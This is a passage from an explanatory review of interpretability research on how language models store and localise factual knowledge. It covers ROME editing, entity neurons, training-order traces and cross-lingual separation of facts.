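The bracket v* − W k* is the difference between the wanted value and the current one. C summarises which keys are common in ordinary text, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia. Multiplying the new W by k* gives exactly v*.

C limits how much an edit changes the answers to other facts. The earlier example of a linear memory had two facts with keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Replacing the value of fact 1 without allowing for the overlap would shift the answer to fact 2 by 0.6 times the change. With C built from these two keys, C⁻¹k* is (1, −0.75). Its dot product with the key of fact 2 is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the edit doesn't change the answer to fact 2. A real MLP probably holds far more facts than it has dimensions, and in that case the formula can only keep interference small.

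In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one essentially every time with the original prompt and in 96.4 percent of cases with a rephrased one. For similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, it gave the true answer the higher probability in 75.4 percent of cases, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the false answers just as reliably, but the true answer was more probable in only 40.4 percent of cases for the similar subjects. In one example, the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model then credited him with inventing the first vaccine, but it did not describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor.

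These results are good evidence that a small, targeted change can alter one fact and leave most related facts unchanged. But ROME relies on the observation that any linear transformation can serve as a memory, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to several weight matrices in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. If many matrices can be edited to store a new association, a successful edit to one of them doesn't show that the old association was stored there.

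An edited fact may also behave differently from a learned one. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) built *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, a tool for inspecting edits, and used it to change Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany in GPT-2 XL. They read the state after each network layer as if it were the model's final output. In the original model, a token associated with South Africa first reached the top ten candidates at network layer 39. After an edit at network layer 17, "Germany" was the top candidate by network layer 24. This is a single example, but it suggests that the edit overrode the original knowledge instead of replacing it where it was stored.

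### When tracing and editing disagree

Hase and colleagues directly tested the link between tracing and editing. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights and 28 network layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they used tracing to measure the recovery at a given network layer and measured how well ROME worked there. If tracing finds the place where a model stores a fact, edits should work best where the recovery is largest.

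The tracing results did not predict editing success. At network layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of network layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. Many facts traced to network layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that editing methods usually change, yet edits within that range still worked.

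ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every network layer tested except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variation on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

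Tracing can also place the same fact in different layers when the prompt is reworded. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris in GPT-2 XL with three phrasings. The result was layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". For the Space Needle's link to Seattle, the result varied between layers 14 and 18. These are case studies, and the researchers call for deeper investigation before drawing firm conclusions.

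Defenders of localisation have several replies. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well, not that each fact has its own network layer, which would explain why edits work at many depths. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many network layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. They also accept that tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, which is a different question from where to change the weights. Benz and colleagues note that although the three phrasings gave different network layers, the results tended to fall in a similar region. Averaged over many facts, ROME works best at roughly the location that tracing identifies, at the subject's last token and in the middle of the network.

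These replies support a weaker claim than the one in dispute. The middle MLPs appear to help recall facts about towers, physicists and much else, so knowing that the model depends on them to recall the Eiffel Tower's location does not reveal what distinguishes that fact from any other. If ROME's account is right, the key distinguishes it, and the key is a pattern spread over thousands of neurons. The fact then has a location in the sense that a direction in the weights is a location, and all facts could still share the same neurons.

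### Entity cells

In a more recent study, *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), Yona, Barzilay and colleagues revive the stronger idea that single neurons matter. They looked for neurons that respond to one person, place or thing however it appears in the prompt. They call these entity cells, after an old proposal in neuroscience that one brain cell might respond only to one's grandmother.

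To find a cell for Donald Trump, the researchers used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They converted each activation to a number z, which measures how far it lies from that neuron's average on 399 generic prompts, in standard deviations. Each neuron's score was then

score = (average z)² / (standard deviation of z across the prompts)

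The formula gives higher scores to neurons that respond both strongly and consistently. For example, a neuron with an average z of 10 and a spread of 2 scores 50, while one with the same average and a spread of 5 scores 20. In Qwen2.5-7B, the highest-scoring neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99 percent of 200 popular entities.

The researchers then intervened on these neurons. Multiplying the activation of the Barack Obama neuron by −3 cut a normalised measure of the model's recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test for this kind of selective loss. The researchers also tested whether activating a neuron could restore recall when the name was missing. They replaced the name in a question with "X", set the model's state at X to an average over many entities, and activated one entity's neuron. A correct answer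 was among the model's top five next tokens for 63.3 percent of the 109 questions that it could answer when given the name. With another entity's neuron, or with the average alone, the figure was 1.8 percent.

The neurons also seem to respond to more than spelling. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "FBI" and the agency's full name also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" in several languages and scripts. Further training on instructions left the top neuron unchanged for 190 of the 200 entities.

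Several details count against reading this as one neuron per entity. In the published list of neurons, Madrid shares its neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Japan with the Empire of Japan, and Troy with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, which is where the researchers measured activity, so some neurons may respond partly to that word. The suppression test is harsher than switching a neuron off, because multiplying by −3 makes the neuron write the opposite of its usual pattern at three times the strength. In the activation test, the researchers chose the best strength for each entity from a range of settings, which they acknowledge may make the result look stronger than it is.

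The larger problem is that the finding transfers poorly to other models. In OLMo-7B, only 37 of the 200 cells passed the suppression test, and 23 of those could also restore knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each had 40 cells that passed, but only five in each could restore knowledge. Yona and colleagues conclude that entity cells are real but vary between models, and suggest that differences in training data might be one reason.

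Even in Qwen2.5-7B, the neurons are better described as access points to facts than as stores of them. A single neuron adds one fixed pattern to a token's state. That pattern could identify Obama to the rest of the network, and the researchers think the facts about him are spread over later parts. If so, suppressing the neuron would block the model's access to those facts without removing them.

### Specialisation across twenty models

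If individual facts had their own neurons, removing the neurons most active for one concept should hurt a model's answers about that concept far more than its answers about others. Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, ran this experiment on 20 open models with questions about 525 people, places, events and other subjects from Wikipedia.

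For each concept, they compared every MLP neuron's average activity on ten questions about the concept with its activity on 50 questions about five unrelated concepts. They then switched off the neurons with the largest differences, in every network layer after the first five, and tested the model again. Their specialisation score is

score = |accuracy on unrelated questions − accuracy on the concept's questions| / accuracy before removal

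with both accuracies in the numerator taken after the removal. They averaged the score over removals of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of the neurons.

Models that knew more about the concepts had higher scores, with a correlation of 0.92. The score rose with size in the Qwen1.5 family, from 0.019 for the model with half a billion weights to 0.184 for the one with 14 billion. Scores were also higher for popular concepts than for obscure ones. In OLMo 2 7B, the score stayed near zero for the first 210,000 training steps and became substantial only after about 600,000.

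Part of this pattern may be an artefact, because a model that knows little about a concept has little knowledge to lose. That could explain the low scores early in training. It explains the effect of size less convincingly, since the two smallest Qwen1.5 models had the same accuracy (61 percent), yet the larger one had more than twice the specialisation score. The researchers also used the same questions to choose the neurons and to measure the damage, so some of those neurons may have been specific to the wording of the questions.

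Hong and colleagues also tried to show that specialisation helps. They trained two models further on texts about ten concepts, adjusting the output patterns of either all the MLP neurons or only those highly active for the concepts. Adjusting only the highly active neurons raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 60 to 67 percent. Adjusting all the neurons gave 63 percent, and adjusting a random selection of the same size gave 58 percent. The reported spreads are wide, but Qwen2-7B showed the same pattern.

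For the 14-billion-weight Qwen1.5 model, which answered 82 percent of questions correctly, a score of 0.184 means that accuracy on the target concept ended up about 15 points below accuracy on other concepts. The researchers had to switch off at least a tenth of the neurons in most of the network to produce this gap. Knowledge does seem to be more concentrated in larger models, but it is still far from being stored separately.

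### Splitting the weights into rank-one pieces

All these methods start from parts that the designers of transformers chose, such as neurons and network layers. The company Goodfire has tried to let the model's own behaviour determine the parts. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a small model with four network layers and 67 million weights. They wrote each of 24 weight matrices as a sum of simple pieces:

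W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + a small remainder

Each piece is a rank-one matrix that reads one direction of its input (v_c) and writes one direction of output (u_c). A single fact in a linear memory has the same form, so the method could in principle find the sort of hidden code that Ramsey and his co-authors doubted existed.

A matrix can be split into such pieces in endless ways, most of them meaningless. The method looks for a split in which the model needs as few pieces as possible on any given input. A second network learns to rate how necessary each piece is for each token, from 0 to 1. A piece rated 1 must stay, while pieces rated 0 must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. During training, the researchers tested random combinations and searched for those whose removal changed the output most.

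The phrase "in any combination" sets a strict standard. Suppose two pieces cancel each other out, so that removing both changes nothing but removing either one alone does. This method counts both as necessary, although a test that only removed them together would not.

The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205, or 2.1 percent, at each token. Many had recognisable roles, such as detecting opening brackets or predicting the rest of an emoticon. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the researchers used the strict test to look for the pieces behind the prediction of "her" after "lost", and found 150. Under a looser test that removed all the other pieces, six were enough to raise the probability of "her" from 58.6 to 89.5 percent. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging way to put some of the other pieces back, the probability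 fell below 0.05 percent. So an experiment that finds a few parts sufficient for an answer can badly underestimate how much of the model is involved.

The model used 160 pieces for the matching sentence about a prince who lost his crown, including 95 of the 150 it had used at the same positions in the princess sentence. One piece on the path that carried the princess's gender was active for female names but also in some scientific contexts. The model thus used only a small part of its weights for each sentence, and most of that part was not specific to the sentence.

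The decomposition is also imperfect. When the researchers removed random combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces, the model predicted text only about as well as the original had after 27 percent of its training. Longer searches found combinations whose removal changed the output drastically. The case studies cover only grammar, pronouns, brackets and emoticons. The researchers also left out the table that turns tokens into numbers, which may hold much of a small model's information about particular words. Nobody has yet used the method to isolate a fact like the Space Needle's location in a large model.

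### What depth contributes

The studies agree more about the order of steps in recall than about where any one fact is stored. Early network layers, where Qwen2.5-7B's entity cells are, appear to combine the tokens of a name into a representation of the thing it names. MLPs in early to middle network layers then add information about that subject at the last token of its name. Later, attention carries the relevant part to the end of the prompt, and the last network layers turn it into a prediction. This sequence fits the long plateau that Zucchet and colleagues observed before their models could recall individuals.

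The boundaries between these stages are loose. In model families other than Qwen, entity cells tend to lie deeper and be more spread out, and Hase and colleagues traced facts in GPT-J to network layers ranging from the first to the twentieth. Benz and colleagues found "Seattle" among the top candidates as early as network layer 2 or 3 when the prompt contained "downtown", probably because the two words are simply associated. Hong and colleagues spared the first five network layers because those usually handle basic text processing, but Yona and colleagues found most of their entity cells in nearly the same layers, so early network layers may well handle both basic text processing and entities.

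None of this divides knowledge by topic. Questions about a chemist and about a court both require the model to recognise a name, retrieve information about it and produce the answer at the end of the prompt, so both use the full depth of the network. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the entity cells for Tokyo, Donald Trump and *Star Wars* are all in the second layer, and those for London, Barack Obama and *Scooby-Doo* are all in the third.

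## The case that successive training leaves layers

The order of training might divide a model's knowledge by period, though neither network depth nor individual neurons seem to divide it by topic. The layered view combines two claims: that knowledge bears a mark of when the model learned it, and that researchers could remove what a later period of training added. Most of the evidence concerns the first claim.

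### Post-training as a thin addition

The best-known version of this view is about post-training. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment, their word for training on instructions and preferences, teaches it which formats to use when it answers people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens. Human judges rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65 percent.

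However, judges of open-ended answers may reward style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 percent of the problems in GSM8K, and the other copy solved 46.5 percent. Yet GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4 percent of the time. As the researchers added more mathematics examples, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. The paper calls the superficial alignment hypothesis an over-simplification at best. The extra examples may have taught the model new skills or made it better at using old ones, and the results do not show which.

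*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defined superficial knowledge as what a model can gain by changing only its final step, which turns the last state into token probabilities. Such changes made a model safer and less toxic, but it still fell short of the fully post-trained model on mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* objects that nothing restricts "superficial" to the last step, and proposes to measure it in bits:

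C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that, given the weights θ, scores at least δ on task T

The program contains whatever adapts the model to the task, such as a prompt, compressed training examples or a compressed change to the weights. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so every measurement is an upper limit on its length. For the version of Olmo 3 with 32 billion weights, taken at the end of its main pretraining stage, 4,358 bits (about half a kilobyte) were enough to reach 72.2 percent on GSM8K. For the seven-billion version, the researchers needed about five million bits to reach their best score, 67.6 percent. Starting from random weights, they never got above 1.1 percent. After post-training, making the program longer than 10,000 bits barely changed the score. This may be partly because the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

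This is good evidence that post-training adds little information compared with pretraining, at least for these tasks. It doesn't show that the added information sits in a separate place, because a few kilobytes of training examples can change every weight in a model.

### Moving post-training to another model

A more direct test is to lift the addition out of one model and put it into another. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, did this with Meta's Llama models. They subtracted the weights of a base model (one that has not had post-training) from those of its post-trained version, and added the difference to a newer base model of the same design:

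new post-trained model = new base model + (old post-trained model − old base model)

Adding the weight changes from Llama 3's post-training to the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 base model produced a model with about 95 percent of the average performance of Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1. It scored 92.3 on GSM8K, up from the base model's 1.3. The base model probably scored so low because it failed to answer in the expected form, since the much smaller 8B base model scored 50.0. On MATH, a harder test, the combined model scored 49.8, almost the same as post-trained Llama 3 (50.0) and far below Meta's post-trained Llama 3.1 (66.2). The weight changes therefore seem to have carried over only what Llama 3's post-training had achieved.

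Post-training does behave here like an addition that can be moved between models. But adding one model's weight change to another can work only if the same weights play similar roles in both, which is plausible for successive versions of one model and unlikely for models that started from different random weights. Cao and colleagues also report that the weight changes from unrelated kinds of post-training were nearly perpendicular, and suggest that different information occupies separate subspaces of the weights. This is weak evidence for separate subspaces, since two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

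### Vectors for years and months

Nylund, Gururangan and Smith used the same subtraction to study dates in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned copies of the model T5 on text from a single year or month, then subtracted the original weights to get what they called time vectors. Vectors for neighbouring years were more alike than vectors for distant ones, and mixtures of two vectors worked for the years in between. When classifying texts by political affiliation, models fine-tuned on only the first or the last year scored about 0.69 out of 1 on the intervening years. A model built from the average of their two vectors scored 0.78, and models fine-tuned on the year being tested scored 0.83.

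These vectors reflect when people wrote the text, not when the model learned it, because every copy started from the same pretrained weights and there was no training order to record. Among the monthly models, one fine-tuned on text from one January also did relatively well on text from other Januaries, presumably because the news covers similar events each winter.

The vectors for different years also did not combine well. When Nylund and colleagues averaged the vectors for all years, the resulting model predicted news text slightly worse than the best single-year model and much worse than a model trained on all the years shuffled together. They also fine-tuned one model on the months in sequence, which, unlike averaging, tests the effect of order. On the political task, the model's performance on each year peaked at the end of that year's data and then declined. On news text, its performance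 on every year kept improving until training ended, though more slowly for earlier years. The model evidently learned much from later news that also helped it predict older news.

### The training-order direction

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, provide the clearest evidence that training order leaves a trace in models. To control the order in which the model learned facts, they replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random aliases such as "sjdhf", which pretraining could not have taught the model anything about. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights, on one group after another, with five passes through each group's data. The data contained four questions and answers about each person, such as when they were born and what they did.

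The researchers then gave the model a question of a kind it had not seen in this training, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded its activations. Averaging the activations within each group gave six points, c₁ to c₆. To look for a direction that tracked training order, they computed

d = average of (c₁ − c₆) over several runs and prompts

The six averages fell along this direction in the order of training and close to a straight line. The method guarantees only that groups 1 and 6 lie far apart, so the four groups between them could have fallen in any of 24 orders. The earlier groups also fell in order along a direction computed from groups 5 and 6 alone, but a few groups fell out of order along directions computed from groups 1 and 2 or groups 2 and 3. Four runs with different aliases gave roughly parallel lines, which suggests that the direction already existed in the pretrained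 model.

Averages can line up even if the individual cases overlap heavily, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained probes on 80 percent of the people and tested them on the rest. The probes distinguished people in the first group from people in the last with over 90 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart, especially early ones. The model could also learn to use this information. After the researchers fine-tuned a version trained in two stages to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?", it was right for 79.8 percent of the aliases it had not seen during that fine-tuning. The researchers do not claim that models use the information without such training.

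The controls support a link to training order. When the researchers mixed all six groups from the start, probes scored 50 percent, as did probes on a model without fine-tuning. The effect appeared in Qwen2.5 models and in training that never repeated a text. It also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B trained with LoRA, which fine-tunes a small addition to the weights. Probes there reached about 85 percent.

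What the direction represents is less certain. It mostly behaves like a scale of recent exposure:

- Groups that the model had not yet seen lay at one end and the most recent group at the other.
- Training on an old group again, as a seventh stage, moved that group to the recent end. Sometimes its neighbours moved with it and their order reversed.
- Going through a group's data 15 times instead of five pushed it further towards the recent end.

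Recency cannot be the whole explanation. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the six-stage model for another 30 passes over all the groups mixed together, which made every group equally recent. The averages kept their original order, and probe accuracy fell only to about 63 percent, with most of the decline in the first few passes. The researchers suggest that nothing in training pushes the model to remove a distinction that does not interfere with predicting the text. They also tested whether the probes were just detecting the model's confidence or the size of its activations. Matching the groups on such statistics lowered accuracy somewhat at a few token positions, but most of the effect remained.

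A further experiment casts doubt on the term "timestamp". The researchers trained a model in two stages that covered the same people with different questions. Probes identified the stage that had contained a particular question only about 60 percent of the time, and after mixed training they did no better than chance. The activations therefore indicate when the model encountered a person much better than when it learned a given fact about that person.

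All six groups share a single direction and differ only in their position along it. Deleting that direction from the activations might stop a probe from distinguishing old names from new ones, but there is no reason to think it would erase only the birth dates of the people in group 3.

### Traces of order in pretraining

The order of training data also leaves a trace in pretraining on shuffled text, which is very unlike fine-tuning in six clean stages. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) wanted to let a developer prove that someone else's model derives from theirs. Their test measures the probability a model assigns to texts from the developer's training data, and correlates this with the order in which the original model was trained on them. Because some texts are easier to predict than others, the tester can first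 subtract an unrelated model's score for each text. The researchers applied the test to more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million.

The order of a shuffled pretraining run thus remained detectable even after further training. But with many texts, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. With 100,000 texts, a correlation of about 0.018 would be enough, which is too weak to show when the model saw any one text. Such a weak relationship probably also explains why *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the Pythia models, found that training order had little effect on memorisation. It counted only passages that a model could continue word for word, which is a much cruder measure than a small change in probability.

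Kuditipudi and colleagues name the effect after the palimpsest, a parchment that someone has scraped and written over. Later training texts weaken the effects of earlier ones but leave traces of them. We would expect this from the fading that Chang and colleagues measured, because the most recent texts have had the least time to fade. The effect does not require the model to store each period of training separately.

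*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* counts against a stronger version of the view, that the order of the material determines what a model builds and when. It compared small Pythia models trained on the same 300 billion tokens in random order and in three sorted orders. The sorted orders were based on the age at which people learn the words, word frequency and the variety of verbs. Sorting also changed when different subjects appeared. For example, the frequency order put more program code near the start, more medical abstracts near the middle and more general web text near the end.

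The researchers calculated 14 measures of the weights, such as their overall size, at points throughout training. They fitted a statistical model to these measures that assigned each point to one of five phases. The phases came in the same sequence whatever the order of the training material, and only the time spent in each differed. If each stretch of material had produced its own kind of structure, some phases might have appeared under one order and not the others.

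The method could easily have missed such differences. The researchers fitted a single set of five phases to all the orders together and used only models with 14 million weights. Their measures are also too coarse to show whether facts from the medical stretch ended up in the same place. Order did affect performance. For instance, reversing the verb-variety order removed much of its advantage in accuracy.

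### Two notions of the current year

The closest thing to two separate layers comes from a study of what year models treat as the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measures both the stated year, which a model gives when asked, and the implied year, which comes from verb tense. After "In 1960 there", a model usually continues with "was", and after a year well in the future it is more likely to continue with "will" or "is". The implied year is the first one for which present and future verbs are together more probable than past ones.

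Models learn the implied year in pretraining. Across 13 base models, it was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. OLMo 2 has two pretraining stages, the second of which is called mid-training. The implied year stayed fairly steady within each stage but moved between them, from 2021 to 2023 in the version with one billion weights and from 2022 to 2024 in the version with seven billion. Counts of how often each tense followed a year in the training data shifted in the same way.

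The stated year becomes consistent only in post-training. Before post-training, the one-billion-parameter version gave different years in response to different prompts, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning, it gave 2023 every time. When the researchers removed the years from the fine-tuning data, it consistently gave 2021. Learning to follow instructions therefore made the answer stable, while the years in the data helped determine which year the model gave.

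Van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to change both years. They put a false current year in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and tested 351 targets from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo 2 1B fine-tuned with such prompts stated the target year in 94.6 percent of cases, but its implied year matched the target in only 1.7 percent and never left the range from 2019 to 2030. They also tried fine-tuning on data with all the years shifted, and two kinds of weight edit. For the stated year they used ROME, and for the implied year MEMIT, a related method that spreads its changes over several network layers. These are the results for two of the targets:

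| Method | Stated year, target 1988 | Implied year, target 1988 | Stated year, target 2041 | Implied year, target 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 1988 | 2022 | 2041 | 2024 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 1988 | 2020 | 2041 | 2040 |
| Edit aimed at the stated year | 1988 | 2023 | 2041 | 2020 |
| Edit aimed at the implied year | 2023 | 1988 | 2023 | 2041 |

The two edits are the strongest evidence for layers. Each changed one year and left the other mostly unchanged, so the model can evidently store something it learned in pretraining separately from something it learned in post-training.

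It is less clear that the implied year and the stated year are separate because the model learned them at different times. The implied year is a pattern of grammar and the stated year is an answer to a question, so they might depend on different weights even if a model learned them together. The second row of the table shows that post-training can also change the implied year, at least for some targets in the near future. The contrast under prompting also varies between models. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the target year and shifted its implied year correctly in 53.3 percent of cases, while Gemma 3 4B matched the target more often with its implied year (39.9 percent) than with its stated year (23.1 percent).

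The shift between OLMo 2's pretraining stages fits poorly with the idea of layers. Before mid-training, the seven-billion-parameter version used verbs as if the present were 2022, and afterward it used them as if the present were 2024. The verb test showed no sign that the earlier present survived underneath.

### From a readable trace to a removable layer

The order of training can be detectable even in a system without layers. The linear memory described earlier stores two facts, whose keys overlap by 0.6, in one grid of weights. After learning fact 1 and then training on fact 2 alone, it recalled fact 2 perfectly but returned a mixture of the two values for fact 1. Comparing the two answers shows which fact it learned last.

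Removal is a different matter. The final weights of any network are its starting weights plus the change made in each stage of training:

θ_final = θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

Subtracting the change made by the last training stage restores the checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, from before that stage. This is true by definition, however thoroughly the network mixes its knowledge, so the subtraction would work equally well if successive training had left no layers.

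Subtracting an earlier change while keeping the later ones tests whether training leaves separable layers, and the linear memory fails this test. Learning fact 1 added v₁ k₁ᵀ to the weights, and learning fact 2 then added (v₂ − 0.6 v₁) k₂ᵀ. Subtracting the first change makes a query for fact 2 return v₂ − 0.6 v₁ instead of v₂, because the second change included a correction for crosstalk from fact 1 that is no longer needed. The first change could be removed without this error only if the two keys were perpendicular.

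The corresponding experiment on a language model would train it on unrelated sets of facts in six stages, save a checkpoint after each, and subtract only the stage 3 change from the final weights. If the stages are separable, the model should lose the facts from stage 3 and keep its general abilities and the facts from the other five. The subtraction has to use the checkpoints immediately before and after stage 3, because the difference from the original pretrained model would include other stages too. *MagMax* (2024), a paper on merging fine-tuned models, points out that when a model is fine-tuned on several tasks in sequence, this difference includes some knowledge of every task so far.

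Two comparisons would make the result easier to interpret. The edited model could be compared with one that had the same training without stage 3, since a clean removal should produce a very similar model. It could also be compared with a model whose weights were changed randomly by the same amount, to show whether the subtraction removed the stage 3 facts specifically or caused general damage. Briefly retraining the edited model on other stage 3 facts could then help show whether the lost facts were gone or only hidden.

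Even a clean result would depend on having the checkpoints. To show that the finished model contains training-order layers, researchers would have to find the stage 3 facts using only the final weights, and remove them more cleanly than a random group of facts of the same size drawn from all six stages. If they could remove both groups equally cleanly, the facts would be separable, but not because of when the model learned them. The model that Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained would suit both experiments, since they know which people it learned about in each stage and analysed checkpoints from after each stage.

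## The case that knowledge divides by how it was presented

OLMo 2's two notions of the current year differ in form as well as in the training stage that produced them, and some researchers think form is the more important division. In their view, a model's knowledge splits by the language, format or task in which it appeared, whatever its subject or date. If so, a model may store the same fact several times, for example once for English prose, once for Arabic and once for multiple-choice questions.

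### Identical text in separate vocabularies

Real languages differ in grammar, subject matter and amount of text, so it is hard to tell which difference keeps knowledge apart. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, removed all of these differences. They took a vocabulary of V = 16,384 tokens and made c copies of it, numbered from 0 to c − 1. Token t in copy j became

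token number = t + jV

If "apple" is token 500 in copy 0, it is token 16,884 in copy 1 and token 33,268 in copy 2. The researchers then trained models on English web text, with an equal share written in each copy. All the copies share the same words, grammar and subjects, but their tokens start out unrelated in the model. Each token number has its own embedding (the row of numbers that represents the token as it enters the network), and every embedding starts out random.

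A model that treated the copies as one language would learn about as fast as a model with a single vocabulary. Howe and Wingate measured how far real training falls short of this:

slowdown = steps to reach a given loss with c vocabularies / steps to reach it with one

With eight vocabularies, a model with 41.9 million weights needed 5.0 times as many steps to reach a loss of 4.5 as it did with one. If the model shared nothing between vocabularies, it would have to learn each one from an eighth of the data, which could take up to eight times as many steps. The smaller slowdown may reflect some sharing, but it may also arise simply because a gradient step on an eighth of a large batch usually makes more than an eighth of the progress of a full step.

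Models with more vocabularies also had a worse final loss at all six sizes tested, from 1.1 million weights to about a billion. After a million steps, a model with 14.7 million weights had a loss of 3.93 with one vocabulary, 4.09 with two and 4.24 with four. Howe and Wingate think that the model learns the same patterns several times and runs out of capacity. In support of this, a second vocabulary filled with random tokens did not worsen the model's English, whereas one filled with Russian or more English did.

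A model can avoid this cost. When the researchers gave matching tokens identical embeddings at the start and let them drift apart during training, the model learned as fast as one with a single vocabulary. They also took a finished single-vocabulary model and duplicated its embeddings and the matching output weights. Its performance dropped, then recovered within 2 percent of the original number of training steps. So there are weights that serve all the copies, but training from a random start does not reach them.

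Howe and Wingate replaced part of the training data with translations, which were passages written twice, in two different copies of the vocabulary. The models quickly learned to predict the second version almost perfectly from the first, but in most cases their loss on ordinary text hardly changed. In models with about a billion weights and eight vocabularies, translations gave no clear benefit until they made up half the data. With two vocabularies, more translations made the loss slightly worse. An extra training objective that pushed the activations for matching texts together also helped more when there were more vocabularies. It removed over 80 percent of the penalty from having separate vocabularies when there were six or eight, 26 percent when there were four, and none when there were two. The researchers have no definitive explanation for why sharing is easier to induce with more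 copies.

### Invented facts in two languages

Average loss says little about individual facts. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured those directly. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and added paraphrases of each to the pretraining data 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages. They then fitted the equation

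accuracy in A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of times the fact appeared in languages A and B. The ratio β_B / β_A gives the value of an exposure in the other language compared with one in the language of the question. If each English exposure raised accuracy on English questions by 0.05 points and each Arabic exposure raised it by 0.01, the score would be 20 percent. These are the scores, averaged over both directions:

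| Languages | 360 million weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | −2.6% | −1.5% |
| English and Arabic | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| English and Arabic, with Arabic words mapped to English tokens | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| English and Russian | 1.9% | – |
| English and Russian, with Russian words mapped to English tokens | 23.3% | – |

The small negative scores are measurement noise around zero. A model that read about Cultramive a thousand times in one copy of English apparently got no better at answering questions about it in the other copy.

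The mapping in the third and fifth rows replaces each word with an English counterpart from a dictionary and keeps the original word order and grammar. It helps because the English tokens match the meanings of the words they replace. When Gaber and colleagues shuffled the Arabic dictionary so that the tokens were still English but the meanings no longer matched, the score fell to 3.0 percent. Writing Arabic in Latin letters gave a score of −0.3 percent.

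The linear memory suggests why separate tokens have such a large effect. A model builds the key for a fact from the tokens in the question. If corresponding tokens in two versions of a question have unrelated embeddings, the versions produce nearly perpendicular keys, so training on one has almost no effect on the model's answer to the other. Both versions could still use the same neurons, so knowledge can divide by how it was presented even if all of it shares one set of weights.

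Partial overlap between tokens is enough to change the result. When the researchers forced matching tokens in the two copies of English to share 20 percent of their embeddings, the score was 8.6 percent. When the tokens shared 50 percent, the score rose to 82.7 percent. Giving matching tokens identical embeddings only at the start of training produced a score of 78.6 percent, so training partly undid the match. Howe and Wingate saw no lasting disadvantage from the same starting point, possibly because average loss is a less sensitive measure.

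Gaber and colleagues trained their models on roughly 20 tokens per weight, the standard ratio a few years ago. Olmo 3 7B was trained on more than 800. Longer training might produce more sharing, although Howe and Wingate trained their smaller models far beyond the standard ratio and still found a large penalty.

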